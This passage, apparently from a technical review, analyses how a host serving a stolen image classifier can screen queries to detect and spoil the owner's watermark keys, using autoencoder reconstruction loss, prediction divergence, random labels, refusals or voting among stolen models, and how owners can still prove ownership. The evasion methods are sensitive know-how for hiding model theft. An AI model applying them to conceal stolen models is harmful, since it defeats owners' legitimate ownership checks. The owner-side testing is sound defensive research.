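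The false flag rate also changes when customers start sending different images. Javid and colleagues provide a rough measure of this, collected for another purpose. They rotated ordinary images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and flipped them upside down, then recorded the average change in reconstruction error. A photograph taken with the phone held sideways would have a similar effect. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that errors follow a bell curve, that the spread stays the same, and that the host keeps its old 95th-percentile threshold.

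| Ordinary images | Average rise in error, in standard deviations | Resulting false flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.44 | 11% |
| SVHN | 0.67 | 17% |
| CelebA | 2.05 | 66% |

Faces are worst affected, probably because almost every face in the training data is upright. The figures come from diffusion models, and the effect could be stronger or weaker in an autoencoder. Still, they suggest that a service with a narrow purpose, such as face recognition, is more exposed to a change in its customers' habits than one that handles all kinds of photographs.

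The host can restore a 5% false flag rate by recalculating the percentile from recent traffic, but it will catch fewer keys if the new images are harder to rebuild. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 52% of the keys with a symbol. If ordinary losses rose by one standard deviation and the host raised its threshold to match, the detector would flag only about 17% of these keys, assuming their losses are as spread out as those of ordinary images. If traffic becomes easier to rebuild, the host can lower the threshold and catch more keys.

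Retraining the autoencoder on recent traffic is riskier, because the traffic may include keys. Bouman and Heskes cite several studies in which autoencoders learned to reconstruct the anomalies in their training data. A few keys would probably have little effect, but the autoencoder might learn to reconstruct a stamp shared by a large batch of keys.

### Judging queries one at a time

A host can combine the losses of an account's queries to expose keys that rarely exceed the threshold individually. Suppose the keys' losses average half a standard deviation above the mean for ordinary images. Under the bell-curve assumption, a single key then has about a 13% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile. If the host instead averages the losses of 20 queries from one account and compares the result with averages for ordinary accounts, it has about a 72% chance of flagging an account that sends only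 keys.

Averaging helps the host less if honest customers send batches of similar pictures, because their averages then vary more. But the host can look for other patterns, such as 20 images with the same stamp or 20 nearly identical losses. Spreading keys over several accounts therefore helps even an owner whose keys have ordinary losses.

### Image size, variety and capacity

The experiments with watermark keys used images of 28 or 32 pixels a side. On larger images, a stamp of fixed size is harder to detect. A colour image of 256 pixels a side consists of 196,608 numbers, and with an error of 0.05 in each, its loss is about 492. A stamp that adds 45 to the loss raises this by only 9%, whereas it makes a 32-pixel image's loss nearly seven times as large. If the owner enlarges the stamp in proportion to the image, the loss rises by the same percentage as on a small image, and the stamp is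 no harder to detect. A host can also offset some of the difficulty by measuring the loss in small patches instead of across the whole image.

Javid and colleagues tested detectors at 256 pixels on a diffusion model trained on human faces. LMD, a reconstruction-based method, did no better than guessing on animal faces (AUROC 0.485) and little better on microscope images (0.552). DUO reached 0.999 on both. High resolution therefore doesn't make odd images undetectable, but these tests replaced the entire image, so they provide little evidence about small logos.

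The number of classes probably matters less than the variety of images it brings. CelebA images are all faces, and a model trained on them rebuilds CIFAR photographs badly. A model trained on the many kinds of object in ImageNet has to rebuild almost anything, so there are fewer images it rebuilds badly. Even so, the reversals on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are nearly the same size, though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

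Capacity is the amount of detail the autoencoder can retain. Denouden and colleagues note that if the compressed description has at least as many numbers as the input, the network can learn to copy everything. Namba and Sakuma's design may do this on MNIST, where the description has 1,024 numbers and a digit has only 784 pixels. The network evidently did not learn to copy perfectly, since the detector caught every logo key there. Making the description much smaller doesn't fully solve the problem, because Bouman and Heskes found their low-loss shapes with only two numbers. A smaller description also makes ordinary images harder to rebuild, which raises the threshold. Without keys to test on, the host has to guess which size works best or make practice keys of its own.

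Detection percentages for small images therefore poorly predict those for a service that handles large ones. An owner needs measurements on the kind of images the service accepts, at the resolution it accepts.

### A check an owner can run

The owner can measure the overlap between keys and ordinary images before embedding a watermark, because reconstruction loss depends only on the images. A reasonable test uses nine autoencoders, with three sizes of compressed description and three random starting points for each size. The owner trains them on about as many images as a host might have, then computes the losses of the candidate keys and a few thousand fresh ordinary images. For each autoencoder, the owner plots both sets of losses on the same axis and marks the 5th and 95th percentiles of the ordinary images' losses.

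If about 5% of the keys lie above the upper mark and about 5% below the lower one, the detector does no better than chance. If a large share lies above the upper mark, an ordinary threshold would catch those keys, and if a large share lies below the lower mark, a host that flags low losses would catch them. The owner should plan for the worst of the nine results, since they don't know which autoencoder a host will use. If that result is 27% and every flagged key fails, about 15 of 20 keys still return their assigned labels, which is enough for a rule requiring 8 matches but not for one requiring 19.

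The owner should repeat the test with ordinary images from another source, such as a different camera or website, to learn how much the result depends on the sample. It is also better to test a few hundred candidate keys generated by the same method, because if none of 30 keys exceeds the upper mark, the true rate could still be as high as 10%.

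## Using the stolen model's own predictions to find keys

On CIFAR-10, reconstruction loss detected only 9% of the keys marked with a grey heart, because a small grey mark barely changes the loss. But the mark makes the stolen model classify a ship as an airplane. If the autoencoder removes the heart, the prediction should change to "ship", whereas the prediction for an ordinary photograph of a ship should stay the same. Namba and Sakuma also use this change to find keys. Lee and colleagues instead test whether an image resembles the class the model assigns to it. Both methods use the model's prediction as well as the image, so they can detect keys that look ordinary.

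### Comparing predictions before and after reconstruction

The host runs the model on the query x and again on its reconstruction AE(x). Each run produces a list of class probabilities that add up to 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far the two lists differ:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = (p + q) ÷ 2

KL(p, m) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

Here p is the prediction for x, q is the prediction for AE(x), and m is the average of the two. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares one distribution with another. (Namba and Sakuma's paper prints the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, which would make every divergence zero or negative.)

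Suppose the model has two classes, airplane and ship. It predicts (0.9, 0.1) for a stamped ship and (0.2, 0.8) after reconstruction. The average is (0.55, 0.45), the two KL terms are 0.293 and 0.258, and the divergence is about 0.275 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.693, when no class has a nonzero probability in both. It also rises when the top class stays the same but its probability falls, so a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) gives 0.063.

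The host flags a query if its divergence exceeds the 95th percentile for ordinary images, which it estimates with the same cross-validation it uses for the reconstruction loss. The comparison requires running the model twice per query, which roughly doubles the computation for the service's predictions. If the host flags the query, it returns the prediction it has already computed for AE(x), so it doesn't need to run the model again.

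Meng had introduced the comparison in MagNet to catch adversarial examples that an autoencoder reconstructs accurately, because their low loss makes them hard to detect. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an additional setting in MagNet's version, a temperature T. In the usual form of this technique, the host divides the model's raw class scores by T before converting them to probabilities. This helps when the model is very confident. Suppose one of two classes leads the other by 20 points in raw score before reconstruction and by 10 afterwards. Without a temperature, both predictions are almost exactly (1, 0), and the divergence is about 0.00002. With T = 10, the predictions become (0.88, 0.12) and (0.73, 0.27), and the divergence rises to 0.018. Namba and Sakuma don't use a temperature, but a host with the weights could easily add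 one.

### Which keys the comparison exposes

The table gives the percentage of keys that exceeded the divergence threshold, followed by the percentage that exceeded either the divergence or the loss threshold. About 5% of ordinary images exceed each threshold.

| Key type (JSD alone / either test) | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word "test" in grey | 0 / 100 | 6.7 / 14 | 95 / 98 | 81 / 92 |
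| Word "test" in blue | – | 4 / 95 | 95 / 100 | 71 / 100 |
| Symbol | 100 / 100 | 32 / 37 | 96 / 98 | 79 / 91 |
| Grey heart | 100 / 100 | 18 / 21 | 97 / 99 | 94 / 96 |
| Red heart | – | 1 / 10 | 18 / 98 | 5 / 99 |
| Image from an unrelated task | 0 / 28 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 27 | 3 / 3.7 |
| Ordinary image with added noise | 6.7 / 49 | 0 / 51 | 65 / 100 | 26 / 100 |
| Adversarial example | 23 / 23 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 20 / 100 | 10 / 47 |
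| Pure random noise | 100 / 100 | 26 / 100 | 66 / 100 | 10 / 100 |

The comparison helps most with grey hearts on CIFAR-10, where it raises detection from 9% to 99%. With red hearts, it catches only 18%, while reconstruction loss catches 98%. The autoencoder probably preserves enough of the red shape in at least some images for the model to keep responding to it.

Adding the comparison increases the number of combinations with at least 95% detection from 15 to 19, out of 34. The number with 12% or less falls from 10 to 4. All the combinations that newly reach 95% are on the CIFAR datasets.

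Handwritten digits used as keys for CIFAR-10 never exceed the divergence threshold. The autoencoder rebuilds a 1 that still looks like a 1, so the model still classifies it as an airplane. Adversarial keys are assigned their correct labels, so an autoencoder that removes the added perturbation should not change the prediction, as Namba and Sakuma acknowledge. The comparison still flagged 6 of the 30 adversarial keys on CIFAR-10, a count that would occur by chance about one time in 300. These keys lie close to the model's decision boundaries, where even slight blurring may change the prediction.

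The weak results on traffic signs need another explanation. The comparison flagged none of the GTSRB keys with added noise, even though reconstruction stopped about 95% of them from returning their assigned label. The predictions did not change enough to exceed the threshold, so about 5% of ordinary signs must have produced larger divergences than any of these keys did. Many German traffic signs are speed limits that differ only in a small number, and an autoencoder trained on about 2,000 images may blur one number into another. If so, many ordinary signs would also change class after reconstruction, and a key that did the same would not stand out.

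On MNIST, the threshold had the opposite effect. The comparison flagged every key with a grey heart, although 96% of them still returned their assigned label after reconstruction. Predictions for ordinary digits must change very little, so a small loss of confidence is enough to exceed the threshold. For example, a change from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.9, 0.1) gives a divergence of only 0.022.

The host therefore has to both flag a key and spoil its answer, and doing one doesn't ensure the other. An owner can't infer the match rate from either column of the table.

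### Combining the two tests

Namba and Sakuma's host flags a query if it fails either test, a rule that their table calls "both".

Two tests that each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary queries will together flag between 5% and 10%. The rate is 5% if the same images fail both tests and 10% if no image fails both. If failures were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Some overlap is likely, because an image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly is also more likely to change class.

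Namba and Sakuma don't report the combined rate, but one of their accuracy measurements implies a minimum. On MNIST, query modification lowered one marked model's accuracy from 99.2% to 91.9%. Ordinary queries that pass both tests keep their original answers, so the host must have flagged at least 7.3% of the test images.

A wrong flag from the comparison will usually reduce the host's accuracy more than one from the loss test. An image flagged for high loss may still get the same answer after reconstruction, but the comparison flags the images whose predictions changed most. Since the original answers were usually right, the new ones will often be wrong.

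The combined test is allowed more false flags than the loss test alone, so the percentages in the table overstate the benefit of adding the comparison. It would be fairer to lower the loss test's threshold to the 90th percentile, which wrongly flags 10% of ordinary images. If losses follow a bell curve with the same spread for keys and ordinary images, this would raise the loss test's detection of the symbol keys on CIFAR-10 from 52% to about 66%, and of the grey hearts from 9% to about 16%. The combined test detects 98% and 99%, so most of the improvement for these keys comes from using the model's predictions.

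A host that wants at most 5% false flags overall can put both thresholds at the 97.5th percentile. It could instead flag only queries that fail both tests. With both thresholds at the 95th percentile, this keeps the false flag rate at or below 5%, and would lower it to 0.25% if failures were independent. This option would suit a host that refuses suspicious queries. The share of keys it would catch is the sum of the published shares that fail each test, minus the published share that fails at least one.

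| Key type on CIFAR-10 | Fails either test | Fails both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Word "test" in blue | 100% | 95% |
| Pure random noise | 100% | 66% |
| Word "test" in grey | 98% | 52% |
| Symbol | 98% | 50% |
| Red heart | 98% | 18% |
| Grey heart | 99% | 7% |

The stricter rule detects the blue word well but detects both hearts poorly, because each heart stands out in only one of the tests. A host that doesn't know what the owner's keys look like would lose a lot of its ability to detect them by adopting this rule.

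### Checking whether an image fits the answer

Lee and colleagues use the stolen model's prediction to choose among their class-specific autoencoders. If the prediction is "cat", the host passes the image to the autoencoder trained only on cats and checks whether the reconstruction is unusually poor for a cat.

Checking a query against the class that the stolen model predicts can expose a key image that nobody has altered. Suppose the owner takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, labels it "cat" and trains the model to return that label. An autoencoder trained on all ten classes might rebuild the photograph with a loss of 8, which is typical. The owner sends the photograph without a label, but the stolen model predicts "cat", so the photograph can also be tested with an autoencoder trained only on cats. That autoencoder might rebuild it with a loss of 20, while nearly all real cat photographs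 stay below 14.

Lee and colleagues measured the difference between each image and its reconstruction in three ways. L1 distance adds up the absolute pixel errors, while L2 distance is based on squared errors, like Namba and Sakuma's loss. Meng had also used both and found that together they covered the two extremes. The third measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two images, rather than between two predictions. It compares distributions, so each image's pixel values must be scaled to add up to 1. After this scaling, a reconstruction that is uniformly darker than the original counts as identical to it.

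Training one autoencoder per class leaves little data for each. Namba and Sakuma's host would have only 50 images per class for CIFAR-100 and about 46 for traffic signs. If the images have no labels, the host can sort them with the stolen model, but any image the model misclassifies will go into the wrong group.

So few images also make it hard to meet Lee and colleagues' target false-positive rate of 0.1%. Having even one image beyond the 99.9th percentile requires at least 1,000 images per class, or 200,000 for TinyImageNet's 200 classes.

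### What the detection accuracies mean

Lee and colleagues tested 11 watermarking schemes on five datasets, for a total of 55 marked models. Their detector reached at least 85% accuracy on 38 of these. This is broad evidence that hosts can find many kinds of keys, but accuracy on equal numbers of keys and ordinary images depends only on the gap between two rates:

accuracy = ½ + (d − α) ÷ 2

Here d is the share of keys flagged and α is the share of ordinary images flagged. An accuracy of 85% means d − α is 70 percentage points. The detector could be flagging all the keys and 30% of ordinary images, or 70% of the keys and no ordinary images. The second result would be excellent for a working service.

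The 0.1% target applied only to training images, so we can't tell from it which is closer to the truth. For unrelated-image keys on TinyImageNet, the false flag rate on fresh images was at least 21%. Using three distances can't explain the excess, because even if exceeding any one threshold were enough for a flag, three thresholds at 0.1% would wrongly flag at most 0.3% of the training images.

The 39.4% accuracy for that model also means that the detector flagged ordinary images more often than keys, by about 21 percentage points. Better thresholds would reduce the false flags but wouldn't by themselves distinguish these keys from ordinary images. The keys may be easy to reconstruct, like the handwritten digits on CIFAR-100.

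The shortage of training images on TinyImageNet can't fully explain the false flags. Every scheme had the same shortage, yet the false flag rate with adversarial keys was at most 13%. Chance differences in training could be responsible, or the two models may have sent different ordinary images to the wrong autoencoders.

Any method that compares an image with the model's prediction can mistake the model's ordinary errors for keys. If the model classifies an ordinary image of a dog as a cat, the image goes to the cat autoencoder and looks just like a mislabelled key. Namba and Sakuma's unmarked models were right on 97.3% of traffic signs but only 66.9% of CIFAR-100 images. On CIFAR-100, a detector that recognised every mismatch between image and prediction would flag all the mislabelled keys, but also the 33% of ordinary images that the model gets wrong, so its accuracy on a balanced test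 would be about 83%. Real detectors will miss some of the model's mistakes, since an autoencoder trained on oaks may reconstruct a maple well enough to pass.

False flags of this kind do the host little harm. The model would have given these customers a wrong answer anyway, so changing the answer can't make the service less accurate and may sometimes correct the error. A reviewer needs to know both the false flag rate and how many of the flagged queries the model originally answered correctly.

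### Unaltered training images with wrong labels

Namba and Sakuma describe their label-changed keys, which are unaltered training images with wrong labels, as undetectable. This is true for a detector that examines only the image, but not for their own comparison of predictions, which also uses the model's response. Their detection results leave out label-changed keys.

They did test whether an owner could verify ownership with these keys while query modification was running. With 20 keys, the check separated marked from unmarked models perfectly on all four datasets. But this doesn't show that the keys escaped detection. An unmarked model would match very few of the randomly chosen wrong labels, so the owner could lose many keys and still tell the models apart.

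Lee and colleagues provide the missing detection results for two of the same datasets. The detection rates below are the lowest consistent with the accuracies. They assume that the detector made no false flags, because any false flags would mean that it also caught more keys.

| Label-changed keys | Detection accuracy | Lowest possible share of keys flagged | Highest possible false flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
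| GTSRB | 85.5% | 71% | 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82% | 64% | 36% |

The detector flagged at least 70% of the keys on traffic signs and about 65% on CIFAR-100. If the keys were indistinguishable from ordinary queries, its accuracy would be about 50%. Keys may be easier for the host to detect on traffic signs because signs of one class look very similar, and a sign with a wrong label will often have the wrong shape or colour for that label.

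Lee and colleagues nonetheless describe the scheme as robust. In their own summary of results, they mark its GTSRB model as broken, and that model is one of the 38 that reached 85%. The CIFAR-100 model is not marked as broken because it falls 3 points short of an arbitrary cut-off. Both results are evidence that label-changed keys can be found, though perhaps with many false flags.

Comparing predictions may also find these keys, depending on how the model has memorised them. Reconstruction blurs the dog slightly. If the model returns "cat" only for the exact photograph, it will return "dog" for the blurred version, and the host will see a large change. If it also returns "cat" for similar images, the answer will stay the same and the comparison will miss the key. The owner would therefore like the model to repeat the memorised mistake on images similar to each key.

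Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) find in *Reliable Model Watermarking* that existing watermarks resist removal largely because the model misclassifies images around each key, and that this makes it easier for attackers to fool the model with small changes to ordinary images. Even using randomly mislabelled images as keys leaves a weakness of this kind. Given those images and their correct labels, Zhu and colleagues search for one small pattern that, when subtracted from the images, makes the model classify them correctly. Adding the same pattern to new images is then likely to make the model misclassify them.

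This search doesn't help a host find keys, because it starts with mislabelled images that are already known. But it suggests that an owner can't enlarge the memorised region around each key without making the model less reliable. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a watermark should rely on unusual correct answers instead of memorised mistakes. The host would then have no mismatch between the image and the answer to detect.

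Before releasing a model, an owner can test whether its predicted labels would expose the keys, but only after embedding them, since the result depends on the marked model's predictions. The owner should run the marked model on the keys and on several thousand fresh ordinary images, before and after reconstruction, and count how many keys' predictions diverge more than those of 95% of the ordinary images do. The owner should then pass the same images through class-specific autoencoders, using the model's prediction for each image to choose the autoencoder. Comparing the keys' reconstruction losses with those of ordinary images the model misclassifies is especially useful. If the losses are similar, a host can catch the keys only by also flagging the misclassified images, which could be a third of the model's traffic on a task like CIFAR-100.

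## What the host returns, and whether ownership can still be shown

After flagging a query, a host can run the model on the reconstructed image, return a random label or refuse to answer. Reconstruction works only if the autoencoder removes whatever makes the model return the assigned label. On MNIST, Namba and Sakuma's host flags every key with the word "test" in grey, but the model still returns the assigned label for 99% of these keys after reconstruction.

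### Match rates after reconstruction

Namba and Sakuma measured how many keys survive by reconstructing all of them, with no detection step. In a working service, any key that the host fails to flag reaches the model unchanged and matches. If d is the share of keys that the host flags and a is the match rate after reconstruction, the owner sees a match rate of about

r = (1 − d) + d·a

For grey "test" keys on CIFAR-10, d is 0.98 and a is 0.069, so r is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.069, or about 0.09. On MNIST, d is 1 and a is 0.99, so r is 0.99.

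The first number in the table (a) is the match rate measured when the host reconstructs every key. The second (r) is the estimated match rate for a host that reconstructs only the keys that either of its two tests flags.

| Key type (a / r) | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word "test" in grey | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.39 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.14 |
| Word "test" in blue | – | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
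| Symbol | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.64 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| Grey heart | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.08 / 0.81 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| Red heart | – | 0.28 / 0.93 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.36 |
| Image from an unrelated task | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.68 / 0.99 |
| Ordinary image with added noise | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.05 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| Adversarial example | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.79 |
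| Pure random noise | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The formula assumes that detection and survival are independent, meaning that reconstruction spoils flagged keys as often as it would spoil the others. This is unlikely to be exactly true, because comparing predictions flags the keys that reconstruction changes most. The estimates are therefore probably a little too high.

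The possible error is usually small, though. Every unflagged key matches, and so does every key that survives reconstruction, so r is at least the larger of 1 − d and a, and at most 1 − d + a. For grey "test" keys on CIFAR-10, r is between 0.07 and 0.09. The limits are at most 0.14 apart for every combination of key type and dataset except adversarial keys on CIFAR-100, where r could be anywhere from 0.56 to 1.

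On traffic signs, the attack fails in the opposite way from MNIST. Reconstruction would cut the match rate of the symbol keys to 0.02, but the host flags only 37% of them, so the owner still sees a match rate of about 0.64. r stays above 0.9 in 11 of the 34 combinations. The attack meets both conditions mainly on the CIFAR photographs, where r is 0.14 or less in 11 of 18 combinations.

A host that holds the weights can also prune the model, and pruning often succeeds where reconstruction fails. On CIFAR-10, the handwritten digits used as unrelated keys all matched after reconstruction, but only 1% matched after Namba and Sakuma pruned the model. Of the grey hearts, 99% matched after pruning but only 2% after reconstruction. Only the adversarial keys kept a match rate above 50% under each attack on all four datasets. The two attacks were tested separately, so a host that used both could lower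 the match rates further, with a greater loss of accuracy.

### Random labels and refusals

Hitaj and Mancini proposed a host that returns a random label for each suspected key. Their paper dates from 2018, and Hitaj, Hitaj and Mancini (2019), in *Evasion attacks against watermarking techniques found in MLaaS systems*, published the conference version. With random labels, it no longer matters what an autoencoder can remove. If the model has l classes, a flagged key matches with a chance of 1 in l, and the owner sees

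r = (1 − d) + d ÷ l

The table compares this with reconstruction for a few of the keys above, using the same detection rates. The last column gives the share of keys a host would still answer if it refused the flagged ones.

| Keys | Reconstruct | Random label | Share answered if the host refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey "test", MNIST | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Grey "test", CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
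| Red heart, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial example, CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Unrelated image, CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Random labels help the host most with keys that it can detect but not neutralise, such as the grey "test" keys on MNIST. They help much less with the unrelated images on CIFAR-10, because the host misses 73% of them.

Hitaj and Mancini also built a different kind of detector, which learns from examples of keys. They expected the owner to use abstract images, as Adi and colleagues do, so they generated some in Python, collected others online, and added an equal number of ordinary photographs. They removed the stolen classifier's output layer and ran each image through the remaining layers to get a list of features. They then trained a small three-layer network to separate the features of abstract images from those of photographs. Training takes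 very little computation because the stolen model already extracts useful features. It requires 50 passes through the data, each lasting less than two seconds on an ordinary laptop.

They built detectors from five ImageNet classifiers, with accuracies between 92.97% and 95.81%. They conclude from this that fewer than 10% of the keys would get past a detector. But if the test images were half keys and half photographs, a detector with 93% accuracy could miss up to 14% of the keys.

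On ImageNet, a random label is right only one time in a thousand, so customers whose photographs the detector wrongly flags will almost always get a wrong answer. Hitaj and Mancini say the quality of service would be high because the stolen model is good, but they don't account for these customers. The detector may also do worse on keys unlike its training examples. Hitaj and Mancini tried adding computer-altered photographs to the training set to widen its coverage, but they give no separate results for these photographs.

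Random answers can also make the owner suspicious. An honest host's classifier will usually label a ship with a small word stamped on it as a ship. A host that draws labels at random may return "frog", and then "truck" when the owner sends the same picture again. The host can make its answers repeatable by computing the label from the image, but the owner can still send the ship without the stamp and compare the two labels.

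The host could make every flagged key fail by returning any label except the one the stolen model gives, but this is also risky. If the owner assigned labels at random, an innocent ten-class model should match about 10 of 100 keys. The chance that it would match none is about 1 in 38,000, so having no matches would also be suspicious.

Reconstruction conceals the screening better when it works, since the autoencoder removes the stamp and the model answers "ship", as an innocent model would.

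Refusing flagged queries could make the owner suspicious, as Hitaj and Mancini warn, and it also shows the owner which keys the host flagged. Suppose the owner sends 20 handwritten digits to a CIFAR-10 service. The host refuses about 5 of them and answers "airplane" to the other 15, so every answer the owner receives is a match. If the host instead reconstructs the flagged queries or randomises its answers to them, the owner receives mismatches along with the matches and can't tell which keys the host flagged.

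### What the service loses in accuracy

For one CIFAR-10 model with a logo watermark, query modification lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91.5% to 89.1%. The table gives the range of losses across all the watermarks that Namba and Sakuma tested, including their own, with pruning for comparison. They tuned the pruning to do the most damage to the watermark.

| Dataset | Accuracy of marked models | Loss from query modification, in points | Loss from pruning, in points |
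|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% to 99.7% | 0.2 to 7.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| GTSRB | 96.8% to 97.7% | 2.6 to 4.9 | −0.5 (a gain) to 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.7% to 92.0% | 1.7 to 2.8 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7% to 68.3% | 2.2 to 5.1 | 4.8 to 11.6 |

On CIFAR-100, query modification usually lowers accuracy less than pruning does. On MNIST, the drop varies among the eight watermarked models, even though the images are the same. It is 0.3 points or less for four of them and more than 5 points for three others. Namba and Sakuma don't explain the difference. A host with some labelled images could measure the drop in accuracy for its own stolen model.

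Reconstructing every query would lower accuracy more than screening them first, because an autoencoder removes useful detail along with the watermark. Most photographs would come back slightly blurred, and some would lose the features that distinguish, say, a cat from a dog. With screening, at least 90% of ordinary queries keep their original answers. Even so, the CIFAR-10 model lost 2.4 points of accuracy with at most 10% of its queries altered, so reconstruction must have changed the model's answer from right to wrong on at least about a quarter of the flagged images.

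Namba and Sakuma say that reconstructing every query reduces accuracy significantly, but they don't give a figure. MagNet's loss of 3.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is a rough guide, though a host with far fewer training images would probably lose more.

Returning random labels would cause more errors than selective reconstruction, because most wrongly flagged customers would get a wrong answer. A host that prefers random labels therefore has a strong reason to flag fewer queries, which lets more keys through.

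Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested hosts that alter every query without screening. They tried reconstruction, blurring, added noise, JPEG compression, flipping the image and rounding the pixel values. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the match rate below a statistical threshold and lowered accuracy by no more than 5 points. The attacks often lowered the match rate, but usually not below the threshold. On CIFAR-10, however, blurring and reconstruction succeeded against abstract-image keys and keys with added noise. On ImageNet, they tested every alteration except reconstruction, because they knew of no autoencoder that could rebuild such images accurately enough.

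A host that screens its queries can alter the flagged ones much more within the same 5 points, so these results understate what query modification can do. They also depend on a statistical threshold, which a match rate well below 1 can still exceed, rather than on Namba and Sakuma's standard of proof.

### A vote among several stolen models

Hitaj and Mancini also describe a host that needs no detector. It steals several models for the same task from different owners, sends each query to all of them and returns the most common answer, breaking ties at random. Good models mostly agree on an ordinary image, so the customer gets a correct answer. On a key, only one model has learned the assigned label, so the others will usually outvote it or tie with it.

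The experiment used seven models trained on MNIST, each with more than 99% accuracy and its own watermark of ten abstract key images with random labels. Each model on its own returned the assigned label for all ten of its keys. When the seven models voted on the label, an average of 25.5% of each owner's keys matched. With three models, the average was 34%.

Both figures are well above the 10% expected from an unrelated model. Ties explain much of the difference. With three models and a key that only one has learned, the other two often disagree, which leaves a three-way tie that the assigned label wins a third of the time. Sometimes another model outputs the assigned label by chance and gives it a majority. If the other models' outputs were uniformly random among the ten digits, the owner would match 43% of keys against three models and 32% against seven. The measured rates are somewhat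 lower, perhaps because models trained on the same digits tend to give an abstract image the same label. With only ten keys per model, the gap could also be due to chance.

For ImageNet, Hitaj and Mancini put the match rate at about 15% with seven models, close to the 1 in 7 expected from seven-way ties. They regard this as successful evasion, but a 15% match rate is very strong evidence of ownership when an unrelated model would match one key in a thousand. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues require 2 matches out of 20 keys for a thousand classes, a threshold the owner would meet about 82% of the time.

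Ownership is harder to show with ten classes. The next table applies the same 99.9% confidence level to the MNIST vote among seven models, assuming each key independently has a 25.5% chance of matching.

| Keys sent | Matches needed | Owner's chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2% |
| 20 | 8 | 11% |
| 100 | 21 | 88% |

The vote therefore hides the theft from an owner with ten keys, as in the experiment, but probably not from one with a hundred. A hundred is plausible, since Adi and colleagues had that many. The host would also have to steal seven good models and run all of them for every customer.

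### When a few matches are still evidence

A lower match rate defeats a rule that requires nearly every key to match. It doesn't necessarily make the result explainable by luck. Suppose an unmarked model returns the assigned label for each key with chance q, independently of the other keys. The probability that it matches at least m of K keys is

P(at least m matches) = Σₖ C(K, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ᴷ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to K

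where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of K. If q is 1 in 100, an unmarked model would match at least 4 of 30 keys with a probability of about 0.0002. The match rate is only 0.13, but luck would produce it about once in 4,500 checks. The owner might well see a result like this, because the estimated match rate for grey "test" keys on CIFAR-100 is 0.14 with query modification running.

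With ten classes and q = 1/10, the same 4 matches would not be unusual, since an unmarked model would get 4 or more about a third of the time. Query modification therefore protects a host best when the model has few classes.

The result depends on q. If the owner drew a separate random label for each key, q is 1 in l, where l is the number of classes, for any unrelated service, even one that reconstructs its queries. Otherwise, the number of classes is not a reliable guide to q. Many of the keys that Namba and Sakuma tested share one label, so for those the owner has to estimate q by measuring how often unmarked models return that label.

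Lukas and colleagues did this for several watermarks. They generated 100 sets of 100 keys for each one and ran them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. They then fitted a bell curve to the number of matches and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it 5% of the time.

| Key type | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Threshold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image with a white square | 0.07 | 0.002 |
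| Abstract image with a random label | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Image from an unrelated task | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary image with added noise | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial example with its true label | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The threshold for abstract images on CIFAR-10 is about what the luck calculation predicts for ten classes and 100 keys. The threshold for white squares is lower because the keys are pictures of cats labelled "dog", and an unmarked model can usually still recognise the cat. So a match rate of 0.09, which looks like chance with ten classes, might be good evidence for a stamp of this kind. The threshold would depend on the stamp, so the owner would have to measure it.

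Noise keys have a much higher threshold, although their assigned label is also one class in ten. A likely reason is that heavy noise makes an unmarked model give the same answer for nearly every image. If that answer is the assigned label, nearly all the keys match, and otherwise almost none do. The matches are then far from independent, and the formula would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Sending 100 keys of the same kind would provide little more evidence than sending one. The owner needs to test more unmarked models or give each key its own random label.

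These models should be independent of the owner's, with different architectures and training runs. Lukas and colleagues used public ImageNet models with many architectures. The owner should not measure q on the model that helped select the keys. In Darvish Rouhani and colleagues' procedure, for example, the owner discards every key to which the original model already gives the assigned label. That model would match none of the remaining keys, even if other unmarked models matched several.

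Lukas and colleagues also note that adversarial training can raise an unmarked model's match rate on adversarial keys, so the owner should include some adversarially trained models among the unmarked ones. On CIFAR-10, the match rate of 0.73 that remains after reconstruction might still support a claim against a threshold of 0.53, but an honest developer's adversarially trained model could exceed that threshold too.

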